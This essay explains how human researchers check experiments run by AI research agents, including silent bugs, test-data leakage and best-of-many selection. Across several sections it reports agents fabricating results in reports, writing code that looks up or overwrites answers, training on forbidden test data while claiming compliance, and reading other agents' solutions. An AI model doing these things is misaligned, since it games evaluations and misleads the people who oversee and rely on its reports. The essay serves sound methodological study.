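# Checking AI-Run Experiments as a Skill of Human Researchers

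## What checking an AI-run experiment involves

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The field advances mostly by experiment. A researcher trains such a program (a "model") on data, measures how well it does the task, and compares its score with another method's. Until a few years ago, people did almost all of this work themselves, but research agents now do it in a growing share of projects. A research agent is a system that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little human input. It is built on a language model, which is software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code.

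When an AI runs an experiment, the person who set the task receives a result they did not produce, usually in a fluent report. Checking means finding out whether the result is right and whether it supports the conclusion drawn from it.

Researchers can already delegate much of a study to AI. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive runs of an off-the-shelf coding agent that was given written instructions. Each time, the agent chose its own question, did the study on a laptop and revised the resulting paper. No human gave research input or had to decide whether a finding was true at any stage. Before each revision, a model from a different family reran the study from its records. Other AI reviewers, which saw only the papers, judged them at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is lower than that of a main conference.

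### One experiment from question to report

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a model better at spotting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researcher has 10,000 images, each with a doctor's diagnosis, and half of them show pneumonia.

The experiment first needs a numerical measure of "better", such as accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly. An agent can propose both the question and the measure, and a poor choice of either undermines every later step. If only one image in twenty had shown pneumonia, a model that always answered "healthy" would have scored 95% while missing every case.

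The next step is the data split. The model learns from the training data. The researcher uses the validation data to compare different versions and settings of the model. Nobody uses the test data until the end, so that the final score estimates how the model will do on new cases. The agent might write a few lines of code that put 8,000 images in the training set and 1,000 in each of the other two. If that code ignores the fact that some patients had several X-rays, images of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well partly by recognising the patient.

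During training, the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the training data. A setting called the random seed determines the random values those numbers start at. Repeating a run with the same seed should give much the same model, while a new seed gives a slightly different one. The agent writes the training code, runs it, fixes crashes and tries different settings. Crashes are easy to notice, but a silent bug is much harder to see because the run finishes normally and returns a plausible but wrong result.

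The new method also needs a baseline, an existing method to compare it with. An agent usually has to choose the baseline, install it and tune it. If the agent tries fifty settings for the new method and one for the baseline, the new method may perform better largely because it was tuned more.

Suppose both models classify the same 1,000 test images, and the baseline gets 900 right and the new method 912. Whether that gain of 1.2 percentage points means anything depends partly on the standard error, which measures how far a score would typically move if the researcher repeated the measurement on a fresh sample. For a share p of n independent cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, it is about 0.95 percentage points, so the gain is barely larger than the uncertainty in either score alone. Because both models classified the same images, the researcher can make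 a more precise comparison by looking at the images where only one model was right. If there are 40 of these, 26 that the new method got right and 14 that the baseline did, the standard error of the difference is about √40/1,000, or 0.6 points. The gain is then about two standard errors, which many researchers would call borderline. Neither calculation includes variation from the random seed, which the researcher can measure only by repeating the training runs.

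Finally the agent reads the logs, draws the charts and writes the paper. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), a report on four attempts at autonomous research, advises taking results from the raw data and not from a model's reading of them, because language models tend to mistake faults for signals. It reports that agents described an average error of exactly zero as "successful hypothesis validation", though on a real prediction task such a result almost always means that something has broken.

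Handing over these stages also changes when a person thinks about the work. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes a human researcher as spending weeks building intuition about a problem, days running experiments and hours interpreting them. An agent generates hundreds of hypotheses in minutes and runs thousands of experiments in hours, and human judgement comes in only at the end. A researcher who wrote the data-splitting code for the X-rays might have remembered, on seeing a suspiciously high score, that some patients appear twice, but someone who receives only the finished paper has no such memory.

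### Four acts that share one name

People use "checking" for at least four activities, which need different skills and catch different faults.

**Rerunning the code** means executing the same program on the same data to see whether it produces the same numbers. AI systems already do this well. On CORE-Bench, a standard test of reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data, they succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later, according to *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Missing material often prevents a full rerun, which needs the run record, meaning the code, logs, data and intermediate outputs that an experiment leaves behind. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 20 had public code, but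 only nine had public random seeds or execution traces, which a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. The paper did not test whether the code still worked, so the share of systems that can be rerun may be lower. A successful rerun shows only that the program gives the same numbers again. The X-ray experiment would return 912 correct answers again because the duplicate patients would still be in its data.

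**Comparing the code with the report** means reading the program to see whether it matches the description of the method. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and founded their own journal. The journal's editor, itself an agent, read the code behind three submissions and found a mismatch in each. In one, a program that should have verified answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Rerunning the code would not have exposed either problem. Reading only the paper does not help much either. Mo cites work by Luo and colleagues on two open-source "AI Scientist" systems, whose faults were found only with access to the logs and code of the whole workflow.

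**Checking the design** means asking whether the experiment can answer the question, even if the code runs and matches its description. If all 10,000 X-rays come from one hospital, the experiment can't show how the model performs at another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that designing experiments is a separate problem from running them. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing power for experiments, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results as conference reviewers would. The agents did all of the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and they presented negative results as real findings when the studies were too small to settle the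 matter. The agents' two papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but a repeat of one case with a different model and different supporting software failed in much the same ways.

**Judging what the result means** comes last. The researcher asks whether the effect is large enough to matter, whether it would hold elsewhere, and whether it has a more mundane explanation. In the 936-study experiment, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which an online service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Maier concludes that the agents were reliable at checking numbers against outputs and code against claims, but much less reliable at judging what the numbers meant. Ding and colleagues see a similar pattern across their 24 systems, where independent checks are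 strongest for coding and execution and weakest for deciding what is worth studying and whether a result is real.

Two numbers measure how good a human or machine checker is. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the checker finds, and the false alarm count is the number of reported errors that are not real. Suppose someone plants 20 mistakes in a set of experiments, and a reviewer finds 12 of them but also raises five groundless objections. The detection rate is 60%, with five false alarms. The detection rate is misleading on its own, because a reviewer who objected to every line would find every mistake without showing which lines were wrong.

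### Why the question arises now

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published the Anthropic essay in June 2026. They write that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers lines that reached production. Anthropic's leaders have estimated the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, which is the kind that matters most here.

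The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic expects the real effect was somewhat smaller.

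As more code moved through the organisation, human code review became "a new bottleneck". Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If checking used to fill a fifth of a project's time and everything else became instantaneous, the project would go at most five times faster, and people would spend all of their remaining time checking. The essay also lists "which results to trust" among the areas where humans still have an advantage "for now", alongside choosing problems and recognising dead ends. Anthropic's test of how well models pick the next step in a research session suggests that the words "for now" should be taken seriously.

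Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a "validation bottleneck" across the sciences. Agents can produce hypotheses and candidate solutions easily, but testing them remains slow and expensive. (Validation here means testing an idea against reality, not using validation data.) Much of the essay concerns laboratory work, where researchers must wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish. Machine learning experiments avoid those waits because they run on computers, but checking them still requires judgement. Rerunning one confirms only the number, whereas a computer can fully verify a formal mathematical proof. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at the company, expects scientists to start their day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. Her colleague Vivek Natarajan warns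 that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output, and the essay notes that catching such errors can take a scientist with deep expertise.

Both companies are developers describing their own field and have an interest in how fast it appears to move. Anthropic published its figures while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, as Fortune (2026) noted. Outside evidence is patchy. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the company's pace of development in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as AP (2026) reported it, was that Anthropic develops its systems around twice as quickly as it did a year earlier. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot retrace METR's reasoning.

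Three chemists at the Russian Academy of Sciences, writing as users of AI, similarly argue in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) that the effort of re-checking results, not the ability to generate them, currently limits AI-assisted research. They also have a system to promote, which would hand most of the re-checking to a machine. Mo goes further and projects that the gap between what science produces and what people can verify could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. This assumes that the length of the tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months while human checking capacity stays the same. It is more believable that the gap will grow than that it will grow by this much, because task length is a loose stand-in for the volume of unchecked results and people can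 use machines to help them check.

If this is roughly right, a researcher's value may come to depend less on producing results than on knowing which ones to believe. Schaffner and Torgler (2026) argue something close to this in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, though they concede that AI can generate plausible critiques too. Is finding flaws in experiments becoming the central human research skill, or will machines take it over soon after they take over the experiments? How will people who rarely run experiments learn to find these flaws? Google DeepMind is concerned that agents could de-skill new scientists before their judgement develops. And if good checkers stay scarce, how effective can human oversight of automated research be?

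## Silent bugs: faulty experiments that look normal

Suppose that, in the X-ray experiment, the code for the new method skips a damaged image file but not the matching diagnosis. Every image after that is paired with a different patient's diagnosis. If this happens at image 7,000 of the 8,000 in the training set, most of the labels are still right and the model still learns. It gets 900 test images right, the same as the baseline, when it would have gotten 912 without the bug. The agent accurately reports every number the program computed and concludes that the new method brings no improvement.

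This is a silent bug: nothing crashed, and the wrong result looks plausible. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a set of repair exercises built from such faults. In one, a full pass through the training data finishes without processing any data. In another, the reported total loss leaves out one of its parts. (The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and training tries to lower it.)

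A crash differs from a silent bug because the program stops, usually with an error message. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) also counts programs that hang forever as crashes, since a simple timer can catch them. A fabricated number is one that no computation produced. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 research runs by agents and found reports that claimed results the agent's own code did not produce, or described methods that the logs showed it never ran. Comparing the report with the run record can reveal a fabrication, but after a silent bug the two may agree perfectly. A poor design, such as taking all the X-rays from one hospital, also differs from a silent bug because correcting the code would not help.

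### Why machine learning is prone to silent bugs

Training partly compensates for faults elsewhere in the program, because it keeps lowering the loss despite them. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models. In one case, the software that loaded a published model had swapped the rows and columns of some of the model's tables of numbers. The tables were square, so they still fitted and no error appeared. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

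Across five models and three training frameworks, Amazon's system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Checks on whole training runs were the first to find 21 of the 61, but only one of those was silent. The system found nearly all the silent problems by comparing a single part of the process with a trusted reference. A falling loss curve, which most people look at first, is therefore weak evidence that a run is correct.

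A second reason is that nobody knows the right answer in advance. An accountant can check a payroll program by working out one employee's pay by hand, but a researcher trains a model because they don't know how well it will do. The starting loss of 17.08 was suspicious only to someone who knew it should have been 1.48, and a new model or method often has no known value to compare against.

The effect of a bug is also often about as large as the improvement a paper claims. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two bugs that together lowered a standard method's average score by up to 5.7 points. Four newer methods reported to beat it had published averages within about three points of one another. Ordinary variation can hide smaller bugs. Earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite found that identical training runs with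 fixed random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points, so a researcher who sees a score two points below expectations has little reason to suspect the code.

Finally, an experiment depends on many layers of software that its author did not write. Of the 61 problems at Amazon, 27 were in outside components that the training frameworks rely on. Each component can pass its own tests and still fail when combined with particular other components.

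### The gradient-accumulation error

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the average loss per token and uses it to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to change each of the model's internal numbers. Large batches often don't fit in memory, so gradient accumulation processes several small batches, adds up their gradients and changes the model once at the end. The result should be the same as for one large batch.

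In several widely used libraries it was not. Suppose one small batch has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0. The correct average divides the total loss by the total number of tokens:

(100 × 2.0 + 10 × 4.0) / (100 + 10) = 240 / 110 ≈ 2.18

The faulty code averaged the two means instead:

(2.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.0

Each token in the short batch therefore counted ten times as much as a token in the long one. The error can go in either direction. If the long batch had a mean of 4.0 and the short one 2.0, the correct average would be 3.82, but the faulty code would still give 3.0. If both batches had the same number of tokens, the two formulas would agree. According to Limozin and colleagues, the bug arose because libraries took the code from the first stage of language-model training, in which programs pack text into pieces of equal length. In later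 stages the examples vary in length, so the bug affects almost every step.

People noticed the bug because two settings that should have been equivalent gave different results. In October 2024 Benjamin Marie found that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on full batches. Unsloth, a company that makes training software, describes its search for the cause in a post, *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). The company kept the total batch at 16 examples, split it in different ways, and found that more splits gave a higher loss. More precise arithmetic made no difference, which counted against rounding error, a popular explanation. When the company removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the division had to be at fault.

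Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) followed a day later and described a fix for the company's Transformers library. Unsloth credits another researcher with first finding the bug in 2021, so it remained in use for at least three years after its discovery. Despite the publicity, Limozin and colleagues reported in April 2026 that two other training libraries, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, still had it. In their tests, correcting this bug alone raised the average score from 48.3 to 49.1. That gain is about as large as the spread between their repeated runs, which helps explain why so many people overlooked the bug.

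### A line of code in the wrong place

The larger of the two bugs that Limozin and colleagues found was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. DeepSpeed can save memory on the graphics processors by moving the optimizer, which applies the gradients, to the computer's main processor. The program should add up the gradients from all the small batches and pass the sum to the optimizer, but the instruction that copied the gradients ran only for the first small batch. If a researcher split each large batch into eight, the optimizer received no gradients from seven-eighths of the data. Moving the instruction out of one branch of the code fixed the problem.

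The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024. The standard way to teach a language model to reason is to train it first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Several papers claimed that blending the two stages worked better. The blended methods ran on a different library, verl, that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the bug lowered only the scores of the standard method they were compared against. After Limozin and colleagues fixed both bugs, the standard method averaged 57.0 on mathematics tests, against 53.2 for the best published blended method. Although the blended methods' figures mostly come from their own papers, and one blended method still led on tests outside mathematics, the papers' main claim no longer holds.

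The evidence for the diagnosis is unusually good. The researchers fixed the bugs separately and then together, trained each version three times, and compared the results with those from verl, an independent codebase. For the first training stage, the repaired code averaged 54.0 and verl averaged 53.8.

Earlier papers contained a clue that something was wrong. They reported that Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the full instructions given to the other models, so they gave it a simpler version. Once the bugs were fixed, it could follow the full instructions. The researchers had noticed something odd but attributed it to the model, which is an easy mistake when nobody knows what the model should be able to do. Several papers repeated the same finding, but this did not expose the bugs because they had relied on the same faulty software or copied the same weak baseline.

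### Faults in the data that reaches the model

Researchers often train image models on randomly altered copies of their data. A program might crop or flip each X-ray at random so that the model doesn't learn to rely on the exact position of the lungs. Several worker processes prepare the images in parallel. Many people who used the machine learning library PyTorch generated the random numbers with NumPy, a separate library, and each worker used to start with an identical copy of NumPy's state. Four workers would then apply the same "random" crop to four different images, and training would continue with less variety than the researcher intended.

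A 2019 blog post, *Python seeds for random number generators with multiprocessing*, explained the problem before Tanel Pärnamaa drew wide attention to it in 2021. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, replied to Pärnamaa that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse". PyTorch's developers then changed the library. A reply on PyTorch's forum, *DataLoader workers generate the same random augmentations*, had openly called the behaviour a known issue and pointed to the documentation. Printing the random numbers would have revealed the repetition at once, but few people had a reason to do so.

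Silent bugs also occur with language models, because they are sensitive to the exact format of their input. Llama 3 expects a special token at the start of each text. Unsloth's Daniel Han described a case in which the training examples began with two of these tokens and the prompts used afterwards began with one. The mismatch lowered the model's accuracy, according to a summary of his 2024 talk by the conference organiser AI Engineer. A researcher reading the text on a screen may not see the extra token, and will underestimate the model if they evaluate it with this mismatch.

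Amazon's checks suggest that formatting is one of the main places to look for silent bugs. Twelve of the 61 problems concerned the tokens a model received or was trained on, and 11 of these were silent. For one model, the software left out the token that ends a reply, so the model never learned when to stop. The rest of each conversation was correct, and the loss fell as usual.

### When sampling and training disagree

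In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers and then learns from the rewards they receive. Writing the answers ("sampling") is slow, so most systems use a program optimised for speed to do it and another program to compute the gradients. Both programs load the same model, so their probabilities for each token should match. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the probabilities differ, and that for certain tokens one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

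Let π(y) be the probability that the training program gives to an answer y, μ(y) the probability that the sampling program gives to it, and R(y) the reward. The method is supposed to average R(y) ∇log π(y) over answers drawn from π, where ∇ is the gradient. The answers actually come from μ, so the gradient is biased.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to rounding. Most systems store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range but is coarse. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16, and about 1.00098 in FP16, an older format of the same size. Two programs that do their sums in a different order round differently, and the differences build up over a long answer. Switching to FP16 nearly eliminated the mismatch in the paper's tests and made training more stable. Yao and colleagues had instead kept BF16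 and weighted each token by π/μ, up to a limit, to correct for the difference. Rounding may not be the whole explanation, since *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists differences in how the two programs implement and order their calculations.

This case is easier to notice than the others because the mismatch can make training collapse. But reinforcement learning was already known to collapse when its settings were slightly wrong, so researchers could easily blame the settings instead of the software.

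### Do agents produce different bugs?

Most of these faults entered shared libraries before agents wrote much research code, and agents that import those libraries get the same faults. The remaining question is which faults agents add themselves.

Studies of human-maintained code provide a rough comparison. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) examined 1,168 reported issues in TensorFlow, another machine learning library, and documented 77 reproducible silent bugs. A later study, which Wen and colleagues cite, found that 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in four such libraries gave incorrect results without a crash. Both figures probably understate the problem because they include only bugs that someone noticed.

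Studies of code written by language models report many faults but seldom separate out the silent ones. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Khomh, 2025) reviewed existing studies and found that the most frequently reported problems were code that does the wrong thing and code that is unstable. Mo cites a 2025 study in which 35% of model-written code was less robust than human code, and missing checks, such as a test for whether a value is present, caused over 90% of the deficiencies. In an experiment, a missing check like this can let code produce a wrong number when it should have crashed. Closer to research practice, Morabito and Wu (2025), in *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, had language models write machine learning software for small devices and found that it often failed in ways that standard validation did not detect.

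The way agents work may matter more than the kinds of mistake they make. Many research agents write hundreds of candidate programs, score each one and build on the best. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports a case in which an agent's program compared labels stored as text with labels stored as whole numbers. The error measure came out at a perfect 0.0, and the search selected the program as its best candidate. This can happen when a program adds a penalty only where two labels match, because the text "3" never matches the number 3 and the total penalty stays at zero. This kind of search favors bugs that improve the score. If 1% of 1,000 candidates have a bug that greatly inflates the score, one of those ten will probably rank first. Meta's researchers responded by taking the scoring away from the agents and hiding the answers from them.

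Running the same agent again may not expose a silent bug. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same 50 software repair tasks five times each. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, and all five fixes were wrong. The wrong fixes for a given task tended to be similar because the agent kept misreading the problem in the same way. GPT-5 is well behind the best current models, so that count is probably out of date. The finding more likely to last is that repeated runs by the same agent are not independent checks.

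It is harder to say whether agents' bugs are subtler than people's, because the known human bugs are a skewed sample. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs agents found in existing software with those its maintainers had fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the bugs the agents found but only 9.9% of those the maintainers fixed. People were more likely to fix failures they could see when they ran the code. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported would stay unfixed for at least a decade. Human-maintained code therefore contains many quiet logical errors that are missing from records of fixed bugs. A fair test would have agents and people write code for the same experiments and then search both sets equally hard for bugs, but no one seems to have done this.

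### A hard case: the approximation nobody mentioned

Suppose an agent is testing whether a model can answer questions about long medical records. To save money, it gives the model only the first 2,000 words of each record. It labels this step "shorten for speed" in a code comment, but reports only that the model "read each patient's record". The run finishes and the score is plausible. Is this a silent bug?

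One answer is no, because the code did what it was meant to do. The fault is in the report, and one added sentence would fix it. But a reader who relies on the report is misled about how the model handles full records, just as if the agent had cut them off by accident. It is also hard to base the definition on intention when an agent wrote the code. Mo points out that an agent's explanation of its behaviour may not reflect how it reached its decision, so its answer about whether it meant to shorten the records is weak evidence.

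People also disagree about what counts as a bug in experiments run by humans. One blog post, *the quest for prng*, argues that the repeated random numbers in PyTorch were "not a bug, but a feature", since copying a process naturally copies its random state. Hugging Face similarly described its faulty loss calculation as mostly a default that users were supposed to change. In both cases the software behaved as written, but many users didn't get what they expected.

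A deliberate shortcut can still cause a silent bug. Engineers chose to use two programs for reinforcement learning because it was faster, and they knew that the programs would not agree to the last decimal place. But the shortcut broke an assumption that the method depends on and biased the gradient, which they did not intend, so it makes sense to call the result a silent bug. Shortening the medical records also caused a silent bug if the answers often lie beyond the first 2,000 words, because the score then no longer measures what the report describes. If nearly all the answers come early, the score would barely change with the full records, and the agent has only left a detail out of its report. Reading the code can't show which is true, so somebody has to run at least some of the full records and compare the scores.

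## Leakage and selection: when test data shapes the result

Leakage happens when information from the test data, or information that nobody would have in real use, reaches training or model selection. It usually raises the score, whereas a silent bug can raise or lower it. The X-ray experiment has leakage if the same patients appear in both its training and test sets.

### How leakage happens

The simplest form of leakage is overlap between training and test data. A program can find exact duplicates, but related cases are harder to spot. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a model meant to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images. Its test set contained different images of patients who were also in the training set.

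Agents that collect their own training data can create overlap between it and the test data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours to train a small language model for a particular benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The rules prohibited training on those questions. An AI judge that read the agents' code flagged 23 violations across five agents, most of them for contaminated training data. Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest average score, accounted for 12 of the flags in 84 runs. Some agents copied the test questions outright. In subtler cases, one agent repeatedly used test questions that a benchmark's publisher had stored under the label "train", and another downloaded a public collection that included problems derived from the benchmark. The agents generally knew the rule and often restated it as they worked, so an agent's assurance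 that it avoided the test data is weak evidence.

Leakage can also happen before training starts, when a researcher prepares the whole dataset at once. Suppose a study measures 10,000 genes in 100 patients, and none of the genes is related to the disease. Some will still match the diagnoses by chance. If the researcher picks the 20 best matches before splitting the patients into training and test sets, the match will persist in the test set, because the researcher used the test patients' data to pick the genes. Splitting the data first prevents this. It also prevents leakage from filling in missing values and from copying rare cases to balance the data, which can put copies of one patient in both sets. These mistakes are easy to make because the steps look like routine data cleaning.

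A third form of leakage involves features, the pieces of information a model receives about each case. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. A doctor assessing a new patient wouldn't have that information, and would hardly need the model if they did. No general-purpose program can rule out this kind of leakage, because someone has to know when each piece of information becomes available and what the prediction is for. Studies that predict future events have a similar problem if the training data is more recent than the test data.

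Finally, an agent may find the answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that the risk of contamination grows when the system under test can use tools. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, agents could reach later versions of the code that already contained the repair. The answers can also be on the same computer. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one agent used a shared version history to read the logs of an earlier study and another agent's unfinished solution. Its instructions had not forbidden this. The researchers discarded the affected runs. They also gave each later agent a fresh copy of the project without the history or the test data, which is more reliable than adding another rule.

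### A long record in other sciences

People made these mistakes long before agents did. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 scientific fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields when last updated in May 2024. The oldest entry is a 2001 review of research on family relations, in which all 15 papers lacked a separate test set. A 2023 review of legal research found leakage or related faults in 156 of 171 papers.

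The total depends on in which fields researchers have looked for errors, so it isn't an error rate. Medicine dominates the list, and AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* attributes this to medical researchers checking one another's work more. The article says the total is probably "a vast underestimate", since systematic searches within a field often find leakage in most of the studies sampled. But Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly. They include test sets that don't represent the population of interest, such as one from an autism study that left out borderline cases. Other researchers might call this poor design.

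Their own reanalysis shows how much leakage can change a conclusion. They examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars with full code and data available. Four claimed that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and they found errors only in those four. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals, and according to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers alone.

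### Picking the best of many runs

A score can also be too high even if no run has any leakage. Suppose an agent trains the same model 20 times with different random seeds, measures each version on the test data and reports only the best score. Even if each score is a fair measurement, picking the highest favors versions that did well on the test data partly by chance, so the reported score tends to overstate how well the model performs.

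The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Assume that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The chance that all 20 runs fall below a given value is the chance that one run does, raised to the power of 20. For that to be an even chance, each run needs a 96.6% chance of falling below the value, because 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5. On a bell curve, this value lies 1.82 standard deviations above the mean. The average of the highest score is slightly greater, at 1.87 standard deviations, because the best run occasionally lands far above the rest:

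1.87 × 0.8 ≈ 1.5 points

The best of 20 equally good runs should therefore beat their mean by about 1.5 points, which is more than the 1.2-point gain in the X-ray experiment. This gap grows slowly with the number of runs, from about 0.9 points for the best of five to 2.0 for the best of 100 and 2.6 for the best of 1,000.

Selecting a model by its test score lets test data influence the choice, so it fits a broad definition of leakage. Selection is still worth treating separately because finding it takes different evidence. A checker can find train-test overlap and faulty preprocessing in the code and data of a single run, but to find selection, they need to know how many runs there were and how the agent chose among them.

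Choosing the model on validation data instead gives a fair test score for that model, but not necessarily for the method. Some seeds produce better models, so the chosen model may still beat the average on new images. Another researcher who trains once with the same method should expect only the average score.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in their own software, which chooses and tunes a model for a table of data. It had beaten two established tools on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But it scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best, while the other tools used the test data once. It also ran for a median of 120 seconds despite a 60-second limit. After the researchers fixed both faults and reran the comparison on 143 of the datasets, its share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead over each of the other tools was no longer statistically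 significant.

Selecting on test scores explained only 4.8 points of that fall, and most of the rest came from the extra computing time. Selection had raised the software's accuracy scores by about 0.27 points, far less than the upper limit of 1.30 points from a standard formula. The formula used the uncertainty in a single model's score, but all the candidates were scored on the same test cases. An unusually easy test set raises every score, so it doesn't help one candidate beat another. A best-of-many calculation should therefore use the spread between runs on the same test set, as in the 0.8-point example. Even 0.27 points could decide many comparisons, because the software's median lead over its better rival was only 0.10 points.

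### How much reuse is too much?

Agents can try hundreds of ideas against the same validation data, so their results on it may eventually become misleading too. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models, and the researchers withheld those from a seventh. Over 34 candidate methods, the error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01 on the six models but rose from 3.90 to 4.00 on the seventh, so the improvement did not carry over to a new model.

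By contrast, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran agents for up to several hundred rounds on eight machine learning tasks and showed them only their validation scores. Performance on separate data, which the agents never saw, closely tracked those scores throughout.

The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. If a researcher compares M candidates fixed in advance on n independent cases, then with 95% probability every score lies within this distance of its true value:

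√(ln(40M)/(2n))

With 5,000 cases, the limit is 1.9 points for one candidate and 3.3 points for 1,000. With six cases and 1,000 candidates, it is 94 points, which is too loose to be useful. The formula doesn't apply directly to an agent that adapts to each score, because different scores could have led it to many candidates it never tried. But Bertran and colleagues also ran agents that learned only whether each model beat the best so far, and these did as well as the other agents or slightly better on new data. This suggests the agents mostly used the scores to choose between broadly different approaches and had little need to exploit quirks of the validation set.

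When the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score "at all costs", the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. To detect this inflation, the researchers gave a fresh agent a brief description of each method and the training data, but no validation data. The fresh agent failed to match the original result in all 38 inflated cases, and in six of the other 64, which were false alarms. The inflation was deliberately severe, and milder cases could be harder to catch.

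Noisy scoring can also be mistaken for overfitting, which means learning the quirks of particular data. Earlier research agents got worse during long searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues traced most of this decline to agents that scored themselves on changing splits of the data, where a lucky split could make a poor solution win. Many people had blamed overfitting. Fixing the split and moving the scoring out of the agents' reach improved their average ranking against human competitors by 13 percentile points after 24 hours and 18 after 72.

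### Four tests of AI scientist systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which Mo cites, shows such faults in complete research projects. The researchers tested two "AI Scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which both take a project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task so that the underlying language models couldn't have seen the answers in their training data. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, to be accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol". The researchers then tested for four failures.

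The researchers first tested whether the systems preferred easy benchmarks. Each system had to choose four datasets from 20 of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group 18% of the time when it had no information about earlier results. When it could see the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones, that share rose to 47%.

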